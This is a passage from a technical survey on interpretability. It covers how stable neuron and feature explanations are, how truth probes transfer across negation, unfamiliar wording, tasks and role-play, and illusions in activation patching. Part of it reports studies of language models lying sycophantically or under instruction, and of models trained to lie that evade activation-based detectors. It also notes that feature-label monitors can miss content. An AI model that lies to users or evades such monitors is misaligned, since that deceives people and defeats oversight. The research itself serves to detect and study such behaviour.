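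Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues read the 2021 result as evidence that none of the corpus-specific themes captures what a neuron encodes (*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, 2023). Their experiments with synthesised inputs suggested that single BERT neurons do not generally represent words either.

### Mixed corpora and narrowly defined neurons

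One reply is that the illusion depends on studying ill-defined neurons in narrow corpora. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models that predict the next token. They chose these neurons by their effect on the output rather than by the texts that most activate them. They calculated the dot product of each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and kept the neurons whose largest dot product was high. A neuron that promotes the word "only" therefore has an identifiable function before anyone looks at the texts that activate it.

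Neo and colleagues then searched 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a training corpus that mixes code, books, academic papers and other text, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They examined 50 pairs, each made up of a neuron and an attention head that passes it information from earlier words, and counted how many of the Pile's component datasets the top prompts came from. The prompts came from at least two datasets for every pair, and from three to five for 37 of them. The researchers argue that consistent behaviour across such varied text is more meaningful, but acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

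For each BERT neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the top ten scores between pairs of corpora. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one corpus outscored every top-ten sentence from the other. Pooling two such corpora would give a top ten drawn entirely from one of them, hiding the neuron's theme in the other. A mixed corpus reduces the problem only if the researcher also looks at the top examples from each component separately.

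Defining a neuron by its output weights is a stronger remedy, but it is hard to apply to truth probes. Anyone can check a next-token neuron against its target in the vocabulary. A truth probe is a direction that a researcher fitted to the model's activations, and a direction that promotes the word "true" does not necessarily represent truth.

### Features in newer models

Much recent work interprets sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and each direction in the list is a feature. Because there are tens of thousands of features or more, researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate a feature most and write a short explanation. Human annotators followed the same procedure for neuron 221, and it misled them.

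In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) explained the same features separately on four corpora to see how much the results depend on such choices. They used about 250 active features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B. They scored each explanation by having a language model predict the feature's activations from the explanation alone, then correlating the predictions with the real values. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The table compares two features.

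| Corpus | Feature 4081, Apertus-8B | Score | Feature 7223, Pythia-160M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (mixed text) | Titles, headings and introductory sentences | 0.675 | Bacterial species, often in infections | 0.874 |
| C4 (web pages) | The end of a phrase | 0.811 | Diseases, viruses and bacteria | 0.881 |
| Wikipedia | Passive constructions with "by" | 0.636 | Diseases and medical conditions | 0.694 |
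| GitHub code | Assembly language, especially comments | 0.484 | Comments about computer viruses | 0.793 |

Feature 4081 is a modern counterpart of neuron 221. Its four explanations have no obvious common concept, and each predicts the activations fairly well in the corpus it came from. Explanations that are worded differently can still describe the same concept. For feature 7223, the idea of infection links the medical explanations to computer viruses.

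It is harder to say how common each case is. Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. When they changed the corpus, reliability was 0.03 for Pythia and 0.16 for Apertus. It was no better, at −0.02 and −0.05, when they kept the corpus fixed and drew different examples from each feature's top 100, so much of the instability may be sampling noise. A feature specific to one kind of text should also score differently between corpora, but this does not readily explain the instability they found between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

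The explanations give clearer evidence of a corpus effect. A text-embedding model measured the average similarity between explanations of the same Apertus feature as 0.878 across different draws and 0.824 across corpora. Even the four unrelated explanations of feature 4081 had a similarity of 0.814, so an average of 0.824 is compatible with substantial disagreement.

Collecting more text from the same source does not solve this. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds on how far a concept's measured match with a neuron can be from its true match. Their framework also covers probe directions and sparse autoencoder features. If the match is the share of inputs on which the neuron and the concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error for every one of |C| candidate concepts is at most

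√[ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n)],

where n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and as many inputs as there were Quora questions, the error is at most 0.6 percentage points. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent samples from one distribution, so this would be a precise statement about Quora questions and no statement at all about novels. Yan and colleagues also measured stability directly by resampling the images used to explain neurons in a vision model, which likewise leaves the distribution unchanged.

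Explanations can also miss inputs that are absent from the available examples. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a method that runs a model on individual vocabulary tokens and very short contexts instead of examples from a corpus. One feature responded strongly to "InThe" and to the Italian "Nella", which means "in the", although neither was among the examples available for explaining it. Another feature would have seemed inactive in a test of single tokens because it stayed at zero for every token in the scan, but it responded to many of the same tokens when they followed the word "Despite".

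Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separated the form of a text from its meaning more carefully. Serbian has two standard alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and examined sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-27B. He kept features that responded to both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose published label described a topic rather than a style or language. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" should therefore have responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in all four forms, but it did not respond to the Cyrillic version.

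At layer 53, such features failed to respond to 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of sentences in Latin-script Serbian and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. At layer 16, the two scripts had almost equal miss rates (20.8% and 21.3%). The selection rule exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian, because every feature had already responded to the English original. It favours neither Serbian script, so the gap between the scripts is better evidence that the form of the text affects the features. Karne suggests that the features work best on forms that were common in the model's training data.

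These labels fail differently from the explanations of neuron 221. In a manual check of features with misses, the labels mostly described the features' own top examples correctly, but they didn't indicate where the features would stop responding. Karne notes that a more general feature may respond instead, so the model may still represent the topic, but a monitor that reads only the labelled feature would miss it.

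## How truth probes behave on statements unlike their training data

Labelled statements show how often a truth probe is right, so they test its direction more directly than looking for a theme among its top-scoring examples. Researchers have tried truth probes on negated sentences, misspelt sentences, arithmetic, exam questions, role-play and deliberate lies. They usually report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 means no signal, and 0 means every false statement outscores every true one.

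Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which the probe classifies a statement as true. The invented scores below use a threshold of zero and show how far the two measures can differ.

| Result on new statements | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe works | 2, 3 | −3, −2 | 1 | 100% |
| Only the threshold shifts | −2, −1 | −7, −6 | 1 | 50% |
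| The signal disappears | −3, 3 | −2, 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The reading reverses | −3, −2 | 2, 3 | 0 | 0% |

A shifted threshold is the mildest of these failures. The direction still orders the statements correctly, and a few labelled examples from the new source are enough to reset the threshold. An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the model may not represent the truth of the new statements, or it may represent it along a direction that the probe misses.

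The clearest sign that a probe direction tracked something other than truth is reversal, where the probe scores nearly every false statement above every true one. Noise or a lack of information can't explain this, because the probe still separates the two groups. It must be responding to some property that goes with truth in the training data and with falsehood in the new data. The main exception is a dataset whose labels mean something different, since swapping the labels turns an AUROC of 1 into 0 without any change in the probe.

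Accuracy can also reveal a reversal if half the statements are true. A shifted threshold can lower accuracy to 50%, but no further as long as at least as many true statements as false ones pass at every threshold. Accuracy well below 50% means that more false statements than true ones pass the threshold.

### Negation

The best-known failure is on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested a type of probe introduced by Azaria and Mitchell, a small non-linear network that reads a statement's activation. They trained it on activations from Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using simple affirmative statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. Across three layers, its accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts, a subject left out of training, but 37% to 41% on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't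 orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so the low accuracy reflects a partial reversal of the probe's output, which a shifted threshold cannot explain.

When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

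The activations may still separate true negated statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on negated statements and tested them on other negated statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained and tested on the original statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96, and the new probes did about as well. Levinstein and Herrmann used a different model, but this result suggests that the earlier failure came from the trained probe rather than the activations.

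In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure by proposing that models represent truth along two directions, one general and one polarity-dependent. True statements score higher than false ones along the general direction, whether or not the statements contain "not". Along the polarity-dependent direction, this order reverses for negated statements. Both directions separate true from false affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two.

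A simplified version shows when the mixture reverses. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Write the activation as

h = a t u + b t p v,

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a and b are the strengths of the general and polarity-dependent signals. On affirmative statements, the difference of means points along au + bv. This probe's score is (a² + b²)t for affirmative statements and (a² − b²)t for negated ones. It therefore works on negated statements if a is larger than b, gives no signal if they are equal, and reverses if b is larger.

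*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how strong the two directions are in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-dependent one. If these shares are proxies for b² and a², a probe fitted to affirmative statements should reverse in early layers and work after about layer 12.

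The measured AUROCs roughly fit this prediction. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on other affirmative city statements. On negated ones, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers. The two-dimensional account may therefore describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

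Probes from different layers can thus classify the same statements differently. A probe from layer 7 and one from layer 20 would agree on nearly every affirmative city statement but disagree on nearly every negated one. The two probes would be tracking different properties if the layer 7 probe tracks the association between a city and a country, which "not" leaves unchanged.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, instead attributed probes' failure on negated statements to weak models. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. In the stronger models, the type of probe made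 little difference.

This is good evidence of a trend, but even an AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success. Bao and colleagues also read each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. The same probes might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later, so the choice of layer could explain part of the apparent difference between models.

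### Unfamiliar wording

Negation changes what a statement means. Haller and colleagues also tested changes that keep the meaning but make the text look less like the model's training data. They took statements from four question sets and inserted one to five typos, added stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, rearranged clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or machine-translated them into French or Spanish.

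They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N is

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)].

Perplexity is calculated from the probability that the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. To check whether perplexity reflects how unlike the training data a text is, Haller and colleagues used OLMo, a model with public training data. Altered text with higher perplexity tended to contain fewer six-token sequences from the training data, with a correlation of −0.69.

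They then fitted a straight line relating AUROC to average perplexity. The table gives its slope for Llama 3.1 8B, where a more negative slope means that AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises. The first two methods are probes that read activations. The third compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers when asked whether the statement is correct.

| Question set | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Asking the model |
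|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (simple statements) | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU (academic and professional exams) | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

The slopes compare rates of decline, not the number of AUROC points lost. The two activation probes declined at similar rates on every set. The paper's main text swaps their slopes on True-False, but the slopes differ too little for this to matter.

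The decline suggests that truth becomes harder to read from the activations. It isn't a failure to transfer from ordinary text, because Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on text with the same kind of alteration. However, they always used the layer that had worked best on unaltered text. The truth of a misspelt sentence may become readable at a different layer, so this choice could account for some of the decline.

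Gaps in the model's knowledge don't seem to explain the decline either. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly, the slope for the non-linear probe was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for the full set in the same analysis.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. On True-False, the non-linear probe's slope was −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and −0.43 for the 8-billion-parameter version. When the models were asked directly, the larger one had the shallower slope, at −0.37 compared with −0.64. The larger model may therefore represent truth in misspelt text in a form that a simple probe at one layer detects poorly.

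Perplexity also doesn't capture everything that harms a probe. Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered AUROC more than the other changes did. Among MMLU topics, electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20, while US history had a perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80. However, the electrical engineering probe had little room to fall because it started with an AUROC of only 0.64. Haller and colleagues excluded their smallest Llama model from the comparison of model sizes for the same reason.

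The results suggest that probes may be less reliable on inputs found by search, which may be much stranger than a sentence with five typos. If the truth signal weakens as text becomes less familiar, other components of the activation will account for more of a probe's score, and two probes that weight those components differently will be more likely to disagree.

### New tasks and new instructions

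A probe can fail even on well-formed statements about familiar facts if judging them takes more steps than judging its training statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. On these statements, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal that the first probe missed. With two cities, the model can compare two facts without counting, and performance already dropped with lists of three.

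Probes trained on arithmetic have a similar limit. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple city statements, their negations and pairs of facts joined by "and". But it did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations still had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59, so there was little linear signal at that layer.

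Adding an instruction to a statement can change the direction a truth probe learns. The same experiments compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the probes trained on the two formats were almost perpendicular in some layers, and a probe trained on bare statements sometimes failed badly on statements with the instruction. Different wordings of the instruction produced similar directions.

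Several controls narrowed down the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing the word "Answer" gave a direction close to the one for bare statements, so the question at the start was not enough on its own to change the direction much. A nonsense opening, "Green table running bright", also changed the direction, though by less than the real instructions did. The direction may change because the activation after "Answer" represents the model's preparation for a reply as well as the statement.

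Instructions also improved some transfers. Probes trained on one-operation arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the simpler factual tasks, and those trained on two operations reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in probes trained on counting. All these models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Its probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct from the activation at the end of the answer. In the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred well among three sets of trivia-like questions but poorly between most other pairs of tasks.

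Using a probe to judge a model's own answers may differ from using it to judge statements given to the model. A model that answers wrongly out of ignorance may not represent its answer as false. The probe may then detect signs of confidence or difficulty, which could easily differ between trivia and algebra.

Azizian and colleagues also tested whether a better threshold would help. They aimed to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a task absent from the training data. The default threshold accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but 69% on the task at the 80th percentile. A calibration method designed for several tasks lowered the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%. This suggests that the ordering of the answers had deteriorated too, because otherwise a good new threshold would have removed most of the wrong answers while keeping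 most of the correct ones.

### Lies and role-play

In ordinary factual data, a true statement is usually also the likely answer, the honest answer and the answer that follows the instructions. In lies and role-play, a statement can have some of these properties without the others.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and transfer among the five domains was good. The researchers then tried two datasets of lies:

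- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answered a science question without any added context. It then saw the question again, along with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, this counted as a lie.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements counted as lies because they went against what the user expected.

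Probes trained on the five ordinary domains had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both datasets. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary domains.

The labels explain at least part of the apparent reversal in this last result. In the expectation-inverted data, false statements are labeled "honest" and true ones are labeled "lie". A probe that learned only factual truth from these labels would learn it backwards and have an AUROC of 0 on ordinary facts. A probe that learned only whether a statement follows the instructions would have an AUROC close to 1, because the ordinary prompt asks for a fact. The AUROC of 0.28 suggests that the probe learned a mixture, with factual truth having somewhat more influence than compliance.

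von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed tests to separate such properties. Each test sets truth against one alternative that a probe might track:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt includes wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers. This makes the model more likely to give a false answer next.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not express it.
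- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

In each of the three tests, a truth probe should score the true answer higher, and a probe that tracks the alternative should score it lower. Von Klinski and colleagues examined eight earlier linear probes, and each failed at least one test. They also trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three. Since the new probe is also linear, its success suggests that the training data was a major cause of the earlier failures.

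The same study collected 8,916 responses from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and others as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The models produced these falsehoods themselves, whereas those in the experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues came from the user's side of the conversation. At first, a probe could predict the label from the system prompt alone, because every false response followed a character prompt and every true response followed the assistant prompt. To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false responses after the same character prompt. Many of the earlier probes failed in this setting, which suggests that some of their apparent success came from detecting the prompt.

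Deliberately trained lying is harder still to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, detection improved with the models' capability. For 13 reasoning models that had learned to lie through extra training, the median balanced accuracies of detectors that read activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. Because it depends on the detector's threshold, a value of 0.50 could reflect either a lost signal or a shifted threshold.

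### Whether the model or the fitting is responsible

There is also substantial evidence that truth probes can transfer well. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed statements joined by "and" or "or", exam questions, trivia and questions about a supplied passage. The probes ranked true items above false ones in all these settings. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Including false worked examples in the prompt caused almost no drop in the probes' performance.

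A control showed that the signal came from the model's training. When Bao and colleagues gave the model random weights, the AUROC for statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The truth of these statements is apparently harder to recover from a random network than the sentiment of film reviews, which was the task in the earlier experiment with random copies of BERT.

A probe that ranked answers well could still have a poorly placed threshold. Bao and colleagues used a probe with a threshold of 0.5 to filter trivia answers, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The filter was useful, but its threshold was lenient for the new task.

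Ying and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on all their domains together performed well on each one, including sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. They concluded that broadly useful directions exist, even though probes trained on single domains often miss them. They also cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

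A truth probe can succeed on every domain in its training data even if the domains share no truth signal. Suppose seven tasks each have their own truth direction, and activations from one task barely vary along the directions of the others. The sum of the seven directions would then work on all seven tasks, but it could fail on an eighth. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. The sum of seven separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven tasks, and both did only slightly worse than specialised probes. When the researchers left one task out of the training data, performance on that task dropped substantially.

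The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* can't be tracking factual truth alone, because it performs well on both the ordinary domains, where it has to score true statements higher than false ones, and the expectation-inverted data, where it has to score them lower. It may track honesty in some broad sense or combine several narrower signals.

The good transfer among the five ordinary domains is better evidence for a shared signal, because each of those probes had trained on only one domain. Ying and colleagues also searched for shared directions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations and repeating the process. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of items correctly, depending on the domain. After they removed the shared directions, new probes still worked on their own domains but were close to chance on the others. The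 same model therefore seems to have both general and specialised truth directions.

Researchers have also disagreed about what the angle between two probes shows. In the experiments by Azizian and colleagues, the ordinary cosine similarity between probes from different tasks was mostly below 0.5, which they took as evidence of separate geometries of truth. Ying and colleagues proposed a different measure,

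cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A close relationship is unsurprising, because a probe whose scores closely match those of an accurate probe should also be accurate.

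The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes differs from the correlation between their scores because of weights along directions in which the test activations barely vary. Suppose two probes share a component of length 1, and each also has a leftover component of length 2. Each leftover component is perpendicular to the shared component and to the other leftover component. The probes' ordinary cosine similarity is 1/5, but if the test activations do not vary along the leftover components, the correlation between the scores is still 1. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although the ordinary cosine similarity between most pairs of domains was near zero.

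Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth separately for each task. The drop in probe performance on tasks left out of training is stronger evidence. But a high correlation between scores does not mean the probes will agree on inputs found by search, because the activations of those inputs may vary along the leftover components.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a new probe was fitted. Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether a trained probe transfers to negated statements, while Haller and colleagues tested whether a new probe can separate true negated statements from false ones, so both results can be correct. The layer, the prompt and the training data can also determine whether a probe succeeds. If a newly fitted probe works where the old one failed, as with the five-city lists, the problem was the old direction.

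Other differences come from the models. New probes also did worse on misspelt text, and prompted lying was easier to detect in more capable models. Training a model to act as a chat assistant can change how it represents truth. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 for sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.62 in the chat version. They used the same fitting method for both, so the lower score probably reflects a change in the model.

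## How patching a direction can produce an effect the network does not normally produce

An accurate truth probe shows that a direction in the activations carries information about truth, but later layers may not use this information, because a network can compute things that never affect its output. To find out whether they do, researchers usually change the activation along the direction and check whether the output changes as expected. Grant and colleagues call such interventions the "final judge" of whether a feature is meaningful, even for features found by other means.

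Changing the activation along a probe's direction can make a model treat false statements as true even if the model does not normally use the information the probe detects. The change can have this effect by moving the activation in a way that ordinary inputs never do.

### Replacing the activation along one direction

In the experiments with the Toronto and Chicago statements, Marks and Tegmark copied a whole activation from one run to another. A narrower patch copies only the projection score on one direction. Let h_A and h_B be the activations on inputs A and B, and let v be a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

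h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

The patched activation has the same projection on v as h_A, and the same projection as h_B on every direction at right angles to v. The network then finishes processing B from the patched activation. If A is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and B is "The Colosseum is in", a successful patch makes the model complete the sentence about the Colosseum with "Paris".

A researcher can take v from a probe or search for it. The best-known search method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher writes down a simple procedure that the network might follow, including its intermediate values. For each pair of inputs A and B, the researcher uses the procedure to work out the answer that should follow if one intermediate value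 came from A and everything else from B. An optimiser rotates the axes of activation space until swapping the first few rotated coordinates makes the network give that answer. The optimiser minimises cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that classifies whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. For example, A, A, B, B is true and A, B, C, C is false. They hypothesized that the network first checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. Swapping activations along learned directions in the first layer gave an interchange accuracy of 1.00, while swapping individual neurons gave at most 0.73.

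In untrained networks that performed at chance, DAS could not raise interchange accuracy above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. This is because a wide random layer contains many accidental mechanisms that the optimiser can exploit.

### A disconnected direction joined to a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how a patch can work along a direction that the network does not normally use. A successful patch needs two things. The projection scores on v must differ between A and B, since otherwise the patch changes nothing, and movement along v must be able to change the output. The illusion arises when v gets these two properties from different directions:

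- A **disconnected direction**, u, has a score that varies with the concept, but the output does not depend on that score.
- A **dormant direction**, d, can change the output, but its score is nearly the same on all the inputs under study.

Patching along u alone has no effect on the output, and patching along d alone barely changes the activation. Now suppose that u and d have length 1 and are at right angles, and let v = (u + d)/√2. Because d·h_A = d·h_B, the difference in scores comes entirely from u:

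v·h_A − v·h_B = (u·h_A − u·h_B)/√2.

The patched activation is therefore

h_B + ½(u·h_A − u·h_B)(u + d).

The patch moves the activation equally far along u and d, but only the movement along d changes the output. A difference along u, which normally has no effect, therefore causes movement along d, where activations normally do not vary.

Patching has the greatest effect along an equal mixture of the two directions, u and d. If v = u cos α + d sin α, patching along v moves the activation along d by an amount proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. Optimising v for a large change in output may therefore produce such a mixture.

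Transformers have many disconnected directions in their multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers. A matrix called W_out converts them into 768 numbers, which are added to the residual stream, a running total of the outputs of all layers so far. At least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions in the MLP activation therefore have no effect on the output.

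Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLP layers that lie between a component that writes a concept to the residual stream and one that reads it later. The concept is present in the MLP's input, so the MLP's activations probably vary with it along some of the directions that W_out discards. And because W_out can usually produce any vector in the residual stream, some direction in the MLP's activations can produce the signal that the later component reads. Both conditions can hold even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

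### A network with three hidden numbers

A tiny network from the same work shows the effect. It takes a number x, computes the activation h = x(1, 0, 1) = (x, 0, x), and outputs (0, 2, 1)·h = 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first entry of h is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries x to the output.

The table shows what happens when we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x′ = 5.

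| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), disconnected | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), dormant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), carries x | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, illusory | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the projection scores are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Patching adds their difference times v, which is (2, 2, 0), to the activation, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is what the network would output for x = 5, although the third entry still has its old value of 1.

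### The name task in GPT-2

To look for the illusion in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads (which move information between token positions) write a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers read the signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, and Wang's team had found no significant contribution from it.

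The new experiment used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The patches were between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and a patch succeeded if it made the model prefer the wrong name. The test sentences used names, objects and templates that did not appear in the training data.

The table gives the average shift in the log-odds between the two names. A shift of 0% means no change, 100% means the names become equally likely, and 200% means the log-odds change sign but keep their original size. The last column gives the share of patches after which the model predicted the wrong name.

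| What the patch replaced | Shift in log-odds | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the MLP direction moved the log-odds nearly halfway to equality, but most of this effect depended on the direction's disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original preference. The disconnected part and the rest of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture the derivation predicts.

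By contrast, the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part. However, the two tests differ slightly in what counts as disconnected. After layer 8, every direction in the residual stream is relevant to at least one later component, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if the three main name-copying heads do not read it. They also argue that the residual stream is a safer place to patch because everything that earlier layers have computed at that position passes through it, whereas the signal can bypass the MLP.

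A control experiment supports their interpretation. The researchers gave an MLP random weights, learned a direction in its activation, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This shifted the log-odds more than the original MLP direction had. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the MLP's position between the two groups of heads than on anything the MLP learned. This result also fits the earlier finding that wide random layers preserve enough information for accurate probes.

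The illusion also appeared in factual recall. In the conference version, published under the same title, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) used DAS to learn directions for 40 pairs of facts in the larger model GPT-2 XL. Patching a direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect. Replacing the whole MLP activation also had a negligible effect.

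At the patched token, such a patch is equivalent to a small permanent change to W_out, similar to the changes researchers make to edit a model's facts. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. This could explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found that successful edits are a poor guide to where a model stores its facts.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". In their best argument, they apply the test for the illusion to (0, 0, 1), the tiny network's supposedly faithful direction.

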